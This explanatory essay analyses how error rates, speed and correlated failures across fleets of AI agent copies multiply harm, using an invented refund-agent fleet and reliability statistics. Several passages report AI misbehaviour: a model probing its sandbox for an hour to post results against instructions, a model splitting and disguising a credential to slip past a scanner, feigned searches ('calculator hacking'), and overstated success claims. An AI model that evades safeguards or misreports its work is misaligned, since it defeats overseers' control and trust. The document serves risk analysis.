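# How scale, speed and correlated action multiply the harm AI agents can do

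## Agents, copies and fleets, and the argument that they multiply harm

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools to take actions, such as sending a message, buying a ticket, editing a file or deleting a record, with limited human direction. Many agents are built around a large language model, a program that generates text. Other software uses that text to operate email, payment systems or databases. One company can run thousands of copies of the same agent at once. Since 2023, several researchers have argued that even an agent that rarely errs may do serious damage if its copies err on the same cases at the same time, faster than anyone can follow.

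No sharp line separates agents from other AI systems. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) contrasts agents, such as a system that plans and books a holiday for its user, with systems that only produce an output for someone to look at, such as a program that labels images. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and lists four characteristics that increase it: the operator leaves open how to reach the goal, the system affects the world without a person in between, it behaves as if it had a measurable objective, and it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. For harm at scale, the lack of a person in between matters most. A clerk can decide not to send a refund letter that a language model has drafted, but if the model is connected to the payment system, the refund is paid without the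 clerk's review.

An action is one tool call or other step by which an agent changes something outside itself. Paying a customer is an action, but looking up the customer's order is not, because it changes nothing. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect with reasonable effort or expense, such as a payment to a stranger or a deletion without a backup. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. As in this example, whether an error is reversible often depends on how soon somebody notices it.

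A copy is one running instance of an agent. Copies share the same model and usually the same instructions. A fleet is all the copies running in the same period.

A firm that wants 10,000 more clerks has to find, train and pay them, but it can add 10,000 copies of an AI agent by renting computing capacity and starting the same program again. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that software agents are so easy to duplicate that developers can spread an enormous training cost over millions of instances. Clerks have different habits, so if one misreads a rule, the clerk at the next desk has probably read it correctly, and one of them may ask. The copies all run the same model, so if it misreads the rule, the whole fleet is likely to make the same mistake.

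Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that a firm cannot simply treat its agents as staff and answer for them as it does for employees, because agents can confuse correlation with cause, may tolerate quite different risks from the firm that uses them, and give no reliable account of why they acted. They also claim that when people behave alike they always do so on purpose. That is too strong, because depositors who rush to empty their accounts at a shaky bank act alike without any agreement. A better contrast is that people usually need some event or rumour before they act alike, whereas copies of an agent do so from the start.

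### A fleet of refund agents

In an invented example, a large retailer runs 10,000 copies of a refund agent. Each copy takes 100 actions a day, each settling one customer's refund, so the fleet takes one million actions a day. Its error rate, the share of actions that are wrong in a way that matters, is one in 100,000. A wrong action might send the money to the wrong account or pay ten times the sum due. On average, ten of the million refunds each day are wrong.

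Two fleets with the same average error rate can fail in very different ways. In the first, errors occur independently, about ten of them on nearly every day. In the second, the agent makes no errors for 999 days. On the thousandth, a bank changes the format of its account numbers, every copy meets one such number, and every copy sends a payment to the wrong account, making 10,000 errors in a day. Over the thousand days, both fleets make 10,000 errors in a billion actions, so their error rates are the same. A manager who inspected two years of the second fleet's records would most likely find nothing wrong.

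Average harm is the total harm divided by the number of days, and it is the right figure for a budget. The harm on the rare worst day determines whether the firm, or the people who depend on it, can cope. Suppose the retailer's staff can fix 200 errors a day at $20 each, and every error beyond those 200 costs $200, because by the time anyone reaches it the money has gone and the customer is furious. The first fleet's errors cost about $200 a day. The second fleet's errors cost nothing for 999 days and then $1,964,000 in one day, an average of $1,964 a day, which is nearly ten times as much for the same number of errors.

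### Where the claim comes from

Chan and colleagues warned of harms that build up slowly across a whole society, where each action looks inconsequential but the combined effect is destructive and hard to repair. They cited evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. Identical copies and speed play little part in their argument.

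Later in 2023 Shavit and colleagues, writing for the AI company OpenAI, added the risk of simultaneous failure. Systems trained in similar ways on similar data may malfunction in similar ways, and a back-up plan that copes with one failure at a time may not cope with many at once. The paper describes a lender whose loan-approval chatbot normally fails 1% of the time, with a few employees on hand for those cases. If a rare fault takes down every chatbot at once, lending stops. Because such faults are rare, an employee who wants to keep enough staff to handle one will struggle to justify the expense based on the chatbot's usual performance.

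Hammond and colleagues broadened the discussion to agents that affect one another. They argue that errors that are acceptable in isolation can compound in a network, and they count weaknesses shared by agents built on the same model as a risk in its own right. One of their cases is the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices suddenly collapsed and recovered. They deliberately exclude any risk that would arise in much the same way from a single system, so they do not address the simple accumulation of independent errors.

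The idea has since reached a wider public. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, warns of a chain reaction among millions of agents, each doing exactly what its owner intended. It opens with a fictional disaster set in 2028. The danger differs slightly from the refund fleet's, because the agents don't have to be copies or even be wrong. A user whose agent books the wrong flight will trust it less next time, the essay notes, but nobody gets that kind of warning about a cascade.

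### The five premises

Put together, these arguments rest on five premises:

1. Every agent has some error rate above zero.
2. The number of actions can grow faster than the error rate falls.
3. Copies tend to err on the same inputs.
4. Copies act faster than people notice an error and stop them.
5. Some harms grow more than in proportion to the number of simultaneous errors.

Few people dispute that AI agents make mistakes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists weaknesses such as being vulnerable to hostile inputs and sometimes failing to follow instructions. Shavit and colleagues add that testing cannot find every failure in advance, because the real world contains many rare situations that nobody thought to test. They note that the same difficulty has slowed the arrival of self-driving cars.

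The premise about growth is more open to doubt. If the retailer's fleet grows tenfold while the error rate halves, daily errors rise from ten to fifty. If the error rate also falls tenfold, they stay at ten. Which happens depends on what firms do. Chan and colleagues give economic reasons to expect growth, chiefly that systems needing less human intervention do the same work more cheaply, so firms that hold back risk losing ground to competitors. These are reasons to expect many more actions, but they give little indication of how quickly error rates will fall, which might be very quickly on a narrow, repetitive task like refunds. Even where the premise holds, its consequence is modest, because the total number of errors rises but each customer still faces a one in 100,000 chance of an error.

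If copies of an agent err on the same inputs, their errors bunch together, which raises the variance in the number of errors but not the average. Copies of a single agent plausibly tend to do this because they run on the same model, but the overlap is imperfect, since language models usually choose their words partly at random and customers word their messages differently. For agents from different firms, it depends on how much they rely on the same models. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many agents, because few developers can afford to train the best ones, although they noted in 2025 that newcomers had begun to produce strong models more cheaply.

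Speed affects how many times a shared error is repeated before someone stops it. If the refund fleet works around the clock, it settles nearly 700 refunds a minute, or about 42,000 an hour. A clerk who misunderstands something for an hour affects perhaps a dozen customers. If the faulty refunds on the second fleet's bad day were spread evenly over 24 hours, a manager who stopped everything after one hour would face about 417 errors instead of 10,000, and a bill of about $47,000 instead of nearly $2 million. Shavit and colleagues doubt that people can routinely catch errors this quickly, since users often lack the time to read activity logs at the speed and scale at which agents produce them. They suggest using a second AI system as a monitor, but note that an input that makes the agent malfunction may make the monitor malfunction too.

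A large number of errors becomes a different kind of event when the harm grows faster than the number of errors. The chatbots in the lending example fail a hundred times as often as usual, and the result is far worse than a hundred ordinary days of trouble, because the employees who handle ordinary failures have run out of hours. But only some harms grow this way. Ten thousand emails with a misspelt name, for example, are about a thousand times as annoying as ten. Other harms level off. Once a faulty agent has emptied an account, further errors can take nothing more from it.

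The bad-day argument does not need the premise about growth, because a fleet of fixed size can still have the one day in a thousand when many copies err together. It does need both shared errors and harm that grows faster than the number of errors. If errors are independent, a fleet almost never makes enough of them at once to overwhelm anybody. If harm is proportional to the number of errors, 10,000 errors in one day cost the same as 10,000 spread over three years, and a firm with enough money can absorb the loss. When both conditions hold, average daily harm also rises, which is why the second refund fleet costs ten times as much per day as the first.

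### Benefits and repairs multiply too

The main reply is that copying agents multiplies their benefits as well as their harms. Hammond and colleagues concede that they almost entirely neglect the potential advantages of multi-agent systems, such as greater efficiency and robustness. Shavit and colleagues call the capacity to act an "impact multiplier" and apply the phrase to benefits first. A radiology tool that can write up scans and ask patients routine follow-up questions would let one radiologist see many more people.

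The agents' errors should also be compared with human ones. Suppose 10,000 clerks did the retailer's refunds instead and erred once in 10,000 cases, ten times as often as the agents. They would make about 100 errors a day, which the repair staff could handle, at a cost of $2,000. The fleet is clearly better than the clerks if its errors are scattered. If they are bunched, they cost $1,964 a day on average, almost as much as the clerks' errors, and the retailer also risks a $2 million day that the clerks would never have caused. These costs are invented, and cheaper repairs or a larger repair staff would make the result more favourable to the agents. The comparison still shows that the reply answers the premises about the average, but answers the others only if bad days are rare enough or mild enough.

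Fixes also spread more easily through a fleet of agents than through a human workforce. A manager correcting a misunderstanding among 10,000 clerks has to reach all of them and hope they listened, whereas an engineer can correct every copy of the refund agent by changing one instruction. In principle, a fleet could therefore make each mistake on only one day.

The benefit of correcting every copy at once depends on timing and on the cause of the next error. Someone has to notice an error before it can be repaired, so the repair comes after the fastest part of the damage, and it does not bring back money that has already left. A faulty change can also reach every copy by the same route as a correction. And a repair only prevents the same error from recurring. If the retailer's bad days all came from changes in account-number formats, one repair would prevent the rest, but if each has a new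 cause, fixing the earlier faults will not prevent the next one.

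## Small error rates across millions of actions

The expected number of errors across a fleet of agents is simply the error rate multiplied by the number of actions. The rate is much harder to measure, because errors as rare as one in 100,000 actions rarely appear in a test.

### Expected errors and the chance of at least one

The expected number of errors is the number of actions multiplied by the error rate. For the refund fleet, that is an average of ten a day, whether the errors occur one at a time or all at once.

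If each action has an error rate of p and errors are independent, n actions all go right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the refund fleet, that chance is 99.995% a day, and a day without errors would come about once in 60 years. But a single copy takes only 100 actions a day and errs about once in 1,000 days, so a manager who watched it for a year would have about a 70% chance of seeing no mistakes.

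The expected number of harmful outputs is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a language model that answers a million queries a day and produces something harmful once in a million. They correctly put the average at one harmful output a day, but they also treat that average as the chance of at least one, which is roughly true only when the average is well below one. Here the chance is 63%, because some days bring two or three harmful outputs and others bring none.

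The refund agent would need an error rate of about one in 20 million, 200 times lower than its current rate, to keep the chance of an error on any given day below 5%.

### Errors inside a long task

The same formula applies to the steps of a single task. Suppose an agent reconciles a supplier's accounts in 100 steps, each step fails 0.1% of the time, and any failed step spoils the result. The task succeeds with probability 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so about 9.5% of tasks fail. With 1,000 steps, 63% fail. To limit failures to 1% of 100-step tasks, the agent could fail at most one step in 10,000.

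This calculation assumes that the agent never catches its own mistakes. If it catches and fixes nine out of ten, only about 1% of the 100-step tasks fail. The calculation is therefore most accurate for actions that can't be undone, such as sending a payment to a stranger, and too pessimistic for mistakes the agent can fix, such as a miscopied figure.

Long tasks also give an agent more chances to get past a safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that staff had told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Project instructions elsewhere asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it, found one, and posted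 to GitHub. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent. An agent that learns from each refusal may do better than this, and a sound barrier may stop every attempt. Still, a safeguard's failure rate per attempt means little without the number of attempts.

### What a clean test can rule out

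Suppose the retailer tests its agent on 10,000 refunds before release and finds no errors. An agent that never errs would produce this result, but an agent that errs once in 100,000 refunds would also produce it nine times out of ten. The usual upper limit on the error rate p is the rate at which a test of n refunds would still find no errors 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

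If a test of 10,000 actions produces no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is three in 10,000. At that rate, a fleet settling a million refunds a day would make 300 errors a day. The true number may be much lower, such as ten or zero, but the test is too small to distinguish these cases. The retailer would need 300,000 error-free tests to lower the bound to ten errors a day, and three million to lower it to one. The fleet settles 300,000 refunds in about seven hours, so the retailer will learn more about the error rate on the first day of real work than in any test it could afford, but any errors that day will affect customers' money.

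The bound also depends on the test resembling the real work. Testing an agent on more of last year's refunds won't show how it handles an account-number format that a bank introduces next month. Models can also often recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.2 read transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean result gives no upper bound on its error rate at work.

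Their alternative was to take real conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Language-model graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic to see how accurate the forecasts had been. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

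The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, the method did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. A service with a million replies a day would have prepared for 17 cases a day and had 352. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the miss to differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers can reduce. They also say that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation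 of one million.

Agents are harder to test this way, because a realistic test of a payment needs a payment system, and an untested agent connected to a real one could do the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, giving it access to the original session, a copy of the code and a record of past tool responses. Another model, asked to pick the real session out of a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the judging model chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This is encouraging for code, where a copy of the files can stand in for the originals. A simulated bank would have to reproduce the real bank's unusual cases, which are the ones that matter here.

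### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

The 3/n bound treats each test as a pass or a fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close it came to failing. Because a model's choice of words is partly random, the same query can produce an acceptable response 999 times and a bad one once. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a given query produces a given bad behaviour the query's elicitation probability.

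Many requests that a model seems to handle safely still have a small chance of getting a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small, openly available models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. For the most resistant of the five models, the share of requests answered harmfully rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

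Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability of each of a few hundred test queries, either by sampling many replies or by computing directly how likely the model is to write a particular harmful sentence. They then look at how the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows. The worst of 100 queries is typically of a kind that turns up once in 100, while the worst of 100,000 is typically of a kind that turns up once in 100,000, which a small test probably doesn't include.

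To get from the small number to the large one, they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. The theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

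log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

One query in n scores above the value at which S = 1/n, so the highest score to expect among n queries is −(log n + b)/a. The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks −log p by the same proportion, in this case a third. The worst query in 10,000 should then elicit misbehavior about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time, even though the model may well have passed all 1,000 tests.

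To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some misses were much larger, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line method. Underestimates are the more serious mistake because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

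Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour. The calculation is the same as for the refund fleet, except that each query has its own error rate. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the behaviour. The experiment closest to agents' actions gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the worst case were off by an average of five percentage points. But choosing an answer is different from acting, and the researchers warn that the results may not carry over to more open-ended situations.

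The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Because it uses only ten scores, it is sensitive to which queries are in the test. Jones and colleagues checked it on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect it to extend to billions of queries but have not shown that it does. Testers must also specify the bad behaviour in advance. The retailer could run each of 1,000 old refunds several hundred times, find those in which the agent occasionally pays the wrong account, and extend the line to a million. This might well reveal that the agent mishandles confusingly worded requests, but it would miss errors caused by the new account-number format, because none of the old refunds contains it.

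Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate the probability of rare harmful replies with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal workings to make harmful replies more common, then weight each harmful reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. A reply that the alteration made 100 times likelier therefore counts as a hundredth of a reply. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They also found that an innocent rewording of a query can change its probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a test with one wording per case can miss failures that other wordings would reveal. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model so that its results on a small set of tasks give a good forecast of its worst case on a larger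 set. Such an agent might err as often as before, but the retailer could better estimate how many repair staff to hire.

### What developers have measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public programming interface in late 2025 and early 2026. To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic had its own model, Claude, read and classify the calls. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%).

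These figures have clear weaknesses. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. Claude could not see safeguards outside the text it was given, and it could not reliably separate real work from simulations. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls.

The study also did not count errors, so it shows how much harm an error could do but not how often errors happen. If a fleet made a million tool calls a day with the average mix, about 8,000 of them would be irreversible actions. If one in 100,000 of those went wrong, the fleet would make an irreversible error about once every 12 days. The average is a poor guide to any particular fleet. For example, nearly everything the refund agent does is a payment.

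Published rates of misbehaviour use other units. The 35.2 cases of calculator hacking were per 100,000 replies. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model as the judge and found severe overstatements of success in 1.8% of sessions in a public collection of coding agents' work. OpenAI described several incidents in detail and paused the model responsible, but gave no rate. After adding new safeguards, it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, without giving a number.

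### What counts as one action

An error rate can vary greatly with the unit used to measure it. A rate of 1.8% per coding session would be about 18 per 100,000 actions if the average session contained 100 actions, and about 90 if it contained 20. This conversion is doubtful, because a false claim of success is a message to the user and may not correspond to any single action.

Anthropic used the tool call as its unit because it could not reliably link its customers' calls into sessions. Many tool calls are lookups, which change nothing. If half the sample were lookups, the irreversible share of the remaining calls would be 1.6%, twice the published figure. An engineer could also split each refund into ten smaller calls, which would lower the refund agent's error rate per call without preventing any errors.

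Some failures come from a combination of actions. In one of OpenAI's incidents, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them later. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a count of wrong actions might have been zero. For the refund fleet, the best unit for counting errors is probably the settled refund, since that is where a customer gains or loses money.

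### Human error as a yardstick

When the number of refunds stays the same, the right comparison is with the people who would otherwise do the work, such as the hypothetical clerks who make errors ten times as often as the refund agent.

The number of refunds may not stay the same, because cheap agents make new work worthwhile. If the retailer starts offering refunds on small complaints it used to ignore, the fleet might settle 20 million a day and make 200 errors, twice as many as the clerks would have made on the original million. Most of the extra customers are better off, so the increase may be worth it, but comparing error rates isn't enough to tell.

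Engineers in dangerous industries usually start instead from how much harm is tolerable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same method, if the retailer can tolerate one ruinous payment a year, a fleet that settles 365 million refunds a year can make at most one ruinous error per 365 million refunds. If the fleet doubles in size, the permitted rate halves. A target based on the clerks' error rate would stay the same as the fleet grew, which makes it too lenient for errors that nobody can reverse.

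### Falling rates and growing use

Daily errors rise only if the number of actions grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. Growth has been measured only roughly. Dynatrace (2026), a company that sells software-monitoring tools, quotes GitHub's chief operating officer as saying that the site recorded a billion commits, or saved sets of changes to code, in 2025, and about 275 million a week in 2026, which is about 14 times the 2025 weekly average. This count mixes human and AI work, so it does not show how fast agents' actions grew. But with 14 times as many commits, the share that are faulty would have to fall 14-fold to keep the number of faulty commits constant.

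Anthropic reports that the number of people using its coding agent, Claude Code, doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and that the agent's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025. The higher success rate does not necessarily offset the growth in users, because its effect on failures depends on the starting rate. If success rose from 20% to 40%, the failure rate fell only from 80% to 60%. If success rose from 40% to 80%, the failure rate fell by two thirds. Anthropic did not give the starting rate, and agents fail far more often on these hardest tasks than on refunds.

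The rates that Williams and colleagues measured in real use changed less. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of less than 1.5. New models can also introduce new errors, as GPT-5.1 did with calculator hacking.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two sets of tasks. Accuracy rose markedly, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly. That score combines whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes such as a new date format, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. The slight improvement suggests that agents which err less often have not become much better at coping with a changed format or signalling when they are likely to be wrong. It does not mean that errors stopped falling, because an agent that fails the same task every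 time counts as perfectly consistent.

All this evidence comes from general-purpose models, mostly in chat and coding, where use seems to have grown faster than error rates have fallen. A narrow, repetitive task like the retailer's refunds is different. The retailer can study each confirmed error and add a check for it, and the number of refunds can't grow much faster than the number of customers.

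## What correlation between errors changes

Even if the retailer knew its error rate exactly, it would not know how many errors to expect on its worst day. That also depends on whether the errors are correlated, meaning that when one copy makes an error, others are more likely to make one too.

### The variance of the error count

Suppose a fleet takes N actions a day and each is wrong with probability p. The average is Np in every case, but the variance, which measures how far the daily count tends to stray from that average, depends on correlation:

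variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of two actions, averaged over all pairs. It is 0 if errors are independent, and 1 if the day's actions are always either all right or all wrong. Np(1 − p) is the variance of independent errors. The factor in square brackets multiplies this variance, because each action can go wrong together with N − 1 others, and each such pair adds a little to the total. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is measured in errors.

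For the refund fleet, N is a million and p is one in 100,000. If errors are independent, the variance is about 10 and the standard deviation about 3, so most days have between 4 and 16 errors. If ρ is 0.001, the bracketed term is about 1,001, the variance is about 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 100.

A correlation of 0.001 between errors matters little for a single copy, raising the variance over its 100 daily actions by only 10%. Over a million actions, a correlation of one in a million doubles the variance. With a correlation of 0.001, if one refund goes wrong, the chance that any other refund that day also goes wrong rises from p, or one in 100,000, to p + ρ(1 − p), or about one in 1,000. A retailer that learns of one wrong refund should therefore expect about 1,000 more among the day's million.

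The number of errors in a day cannot fall below zero, so an average of 10 with a standard deviation of 100 must mean many days with few or no errors and a few days with very many. The formula does not determine how rare the bad days are or how many errors occur on them. In one common statistical model, in which the error rate itself varies from day to day, about 93% of days have no errors, and six or seven days a year have more than 100.

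A larger fleet does not smooth this out. If errors are independent, a fleet a hundred times larger averages 1,000 errors a day with a standard deviation of about 32, so the daily swing shrinks from about a third of the average to 3%. With ρ at 0.001, the standard deviation rises to about 10,000, still ten times the average. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes a similar argument about financial firms whose agents run on the same model. A fault in that model sets a minimum for the average loss on the worst days, and adding agents does not lower that minimum. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it supports the direction of the effect but does not estimate its size.

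### Two fleets with the same average

The scattered and bunched refund fleets both average ten errors a day. The scattered fleet's errors are independent, while the bunched fleet errs only when something like a new account-number format triggers it. If the trigger comes on one day in 1,000 and makes 1% of that day's actions fail, the bunched fleet's ρ is about 0.01.

Suppose the retailer has halved its repair staff, who can now fix 100 errors a day. The scattered fleet practically never makes that many, so its errors do no lasting harm. But after the bunched fleet's bad day, 9,900 errors are still unfixed. Clearing them takes another 99 days, and by then much of the money can't be recovered.

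Splitting the fleet between two unrelated models barely reduces the number of errors that staff can't fix the same day. If each model has its own trigger on one day in 1,000, bad days come twice as often and bring 5,000 errors each. Over 1,000 days, the number of errors left over falls only from 9,900 to about 9,800. The retailer would need 100 unrelated models to keep every bad day within the staff's capacity. Two models would still be worth having if 10,000 errors in a day would bankrupt the retailer and 5,000 would not.

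The records of the fleet with bunched errors are weak evidence of how often bad days happen, because the relevant sample size is the number of days, not the number of refunds. If the fleet settles a billion refunds over 1,000 days with no bad day, the 3/n rule implies only that the rate of bad days is probably below three in 1,000.

### Common causes, cascades, coordination and coincidence

Errors can occur together for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

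A common cause is a fault in a model, set of instructions, input or supplier that the copies share. It makes each copy err without any contact between them, so separating the copies doesn't prevent the errors. The retailer has to correct whatever they share or rely on it less. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that even models from different companies can share blind spots.

In a cascade, one error causes the next. A copy might wrongly mark a product as recalled, and other copies might then refund everyone who bought it. A barrier that kept the other copies from reading that note would leave one error instead of thousands. The size of a cascade depends on how many further errors each error causes on average. If that number is 0.5, each original error leads to two errors in total, counting itself, and if it is 0.9, to ten. If it is above one, the errors can keep multiplying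 until there are no more copies to make them or customers to affect. The variance formula holds the error rate fixed, but a cascade raises it, because the later errors would not otherwise have happened.

Deliberate coordination requires someone with a plan. A fraudster who finds a message that fools the refund agent can send it to every copy at once. The copies then err for the same reason, but the fraudster chooses the time and the size of the payments. Nagaraj and Lee note that a shared model is an attractive target if the attacker's gain grows with the number of copies while the cost of the attack does not. Agents can also coordinate with each other. Gradient Institute reports that in 2026, agents in training and testing at leading AI developers found one another and began working together without explicit instructions, though each was meant to work alone.

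Some errors occur together by coincidence. On a day when the scattered fleet makes ten errors, there is an 89% chance that at least two of them fall within the same clock hour. A manager who sees two wrong refunds in an hour therefore has no reason to suspect a shared fault, though a hundred in an hour would be too many for chance.

Collusion, shared weaknesses and spreading errors can look alike in a log. Thousands of copies of an agent can make the same wrong payment in the same minute without any contact, because they are identical programs responding to the same input. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a guide for organisations that run several agents, separates shared weaknesses ("monoculture collapse") from errors that spread between agents. It also describes "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's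 errors instead of judging independently. An organisation can create this kind of cascade by accident when it shows one agent's answer to another and asks whether it is correct.

### Why copies are weak checkers

A retailer worried about wrong refunds might ask ten more copies of the same model to review each one. Suppose n equally reliable reviewers each estimate the sum due, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The average of their estimates is then as precise as the average of

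n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. If ρ is 0, ten reviewers are worth ten. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, and even a thousand reviewers would be worth less than two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the general problem and found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The value of each additional source, Clemen and Winkler add, can fall very rapidly.

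By the same formula, correlation limits what the retailer can learn from its own records. If ρ is 0.001, a million refunds from one day estimate the average error rate only about as precisely as 1,000 independent refunds would.

Suppose each reviewer can block a refund and misses one wrong refund in ten. Two independent reviewers would both miss one in 100, but if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, they would both miss 5.5 in 100. In a simple model of that correlation, all the reviewers give the same verdict half the time and judge independently the other half. Ten reviewers would then still miss about 5 in 100, so the last eight would catch only about 0.5 of the 5.5 that the first two missed.

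A second copy may catch an error that the first made by chance, but it is much less likely to catch a misunderstanding that every copy shares, such as a misreading of the new account-number format. If ten copies misread it, a manager would see ten approvals. Gradient Institute suggests treating unanimous agreement on an unfamiliar or ambiguous case as a possible warning sign. This is sensible, but it works only if someone other than the copies can tell which cases are unfamiliar.

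### Independently written programs

Engineers have long used spare parts to make machines more reliable, since parts that wear out usually fail at different times. From the late 1970s, some computer scientists proposed doing the same with software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the machine acts on the output most of the programs produce. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the report of a NASA-led study, explains that the value of this method depends on how far design mistakes cause independent failures.

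Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar signals and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

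Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities, so copying between classmates does not explain them. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only if it is zero. Although the programmers worked separately, they gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had given them the most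 trouble.

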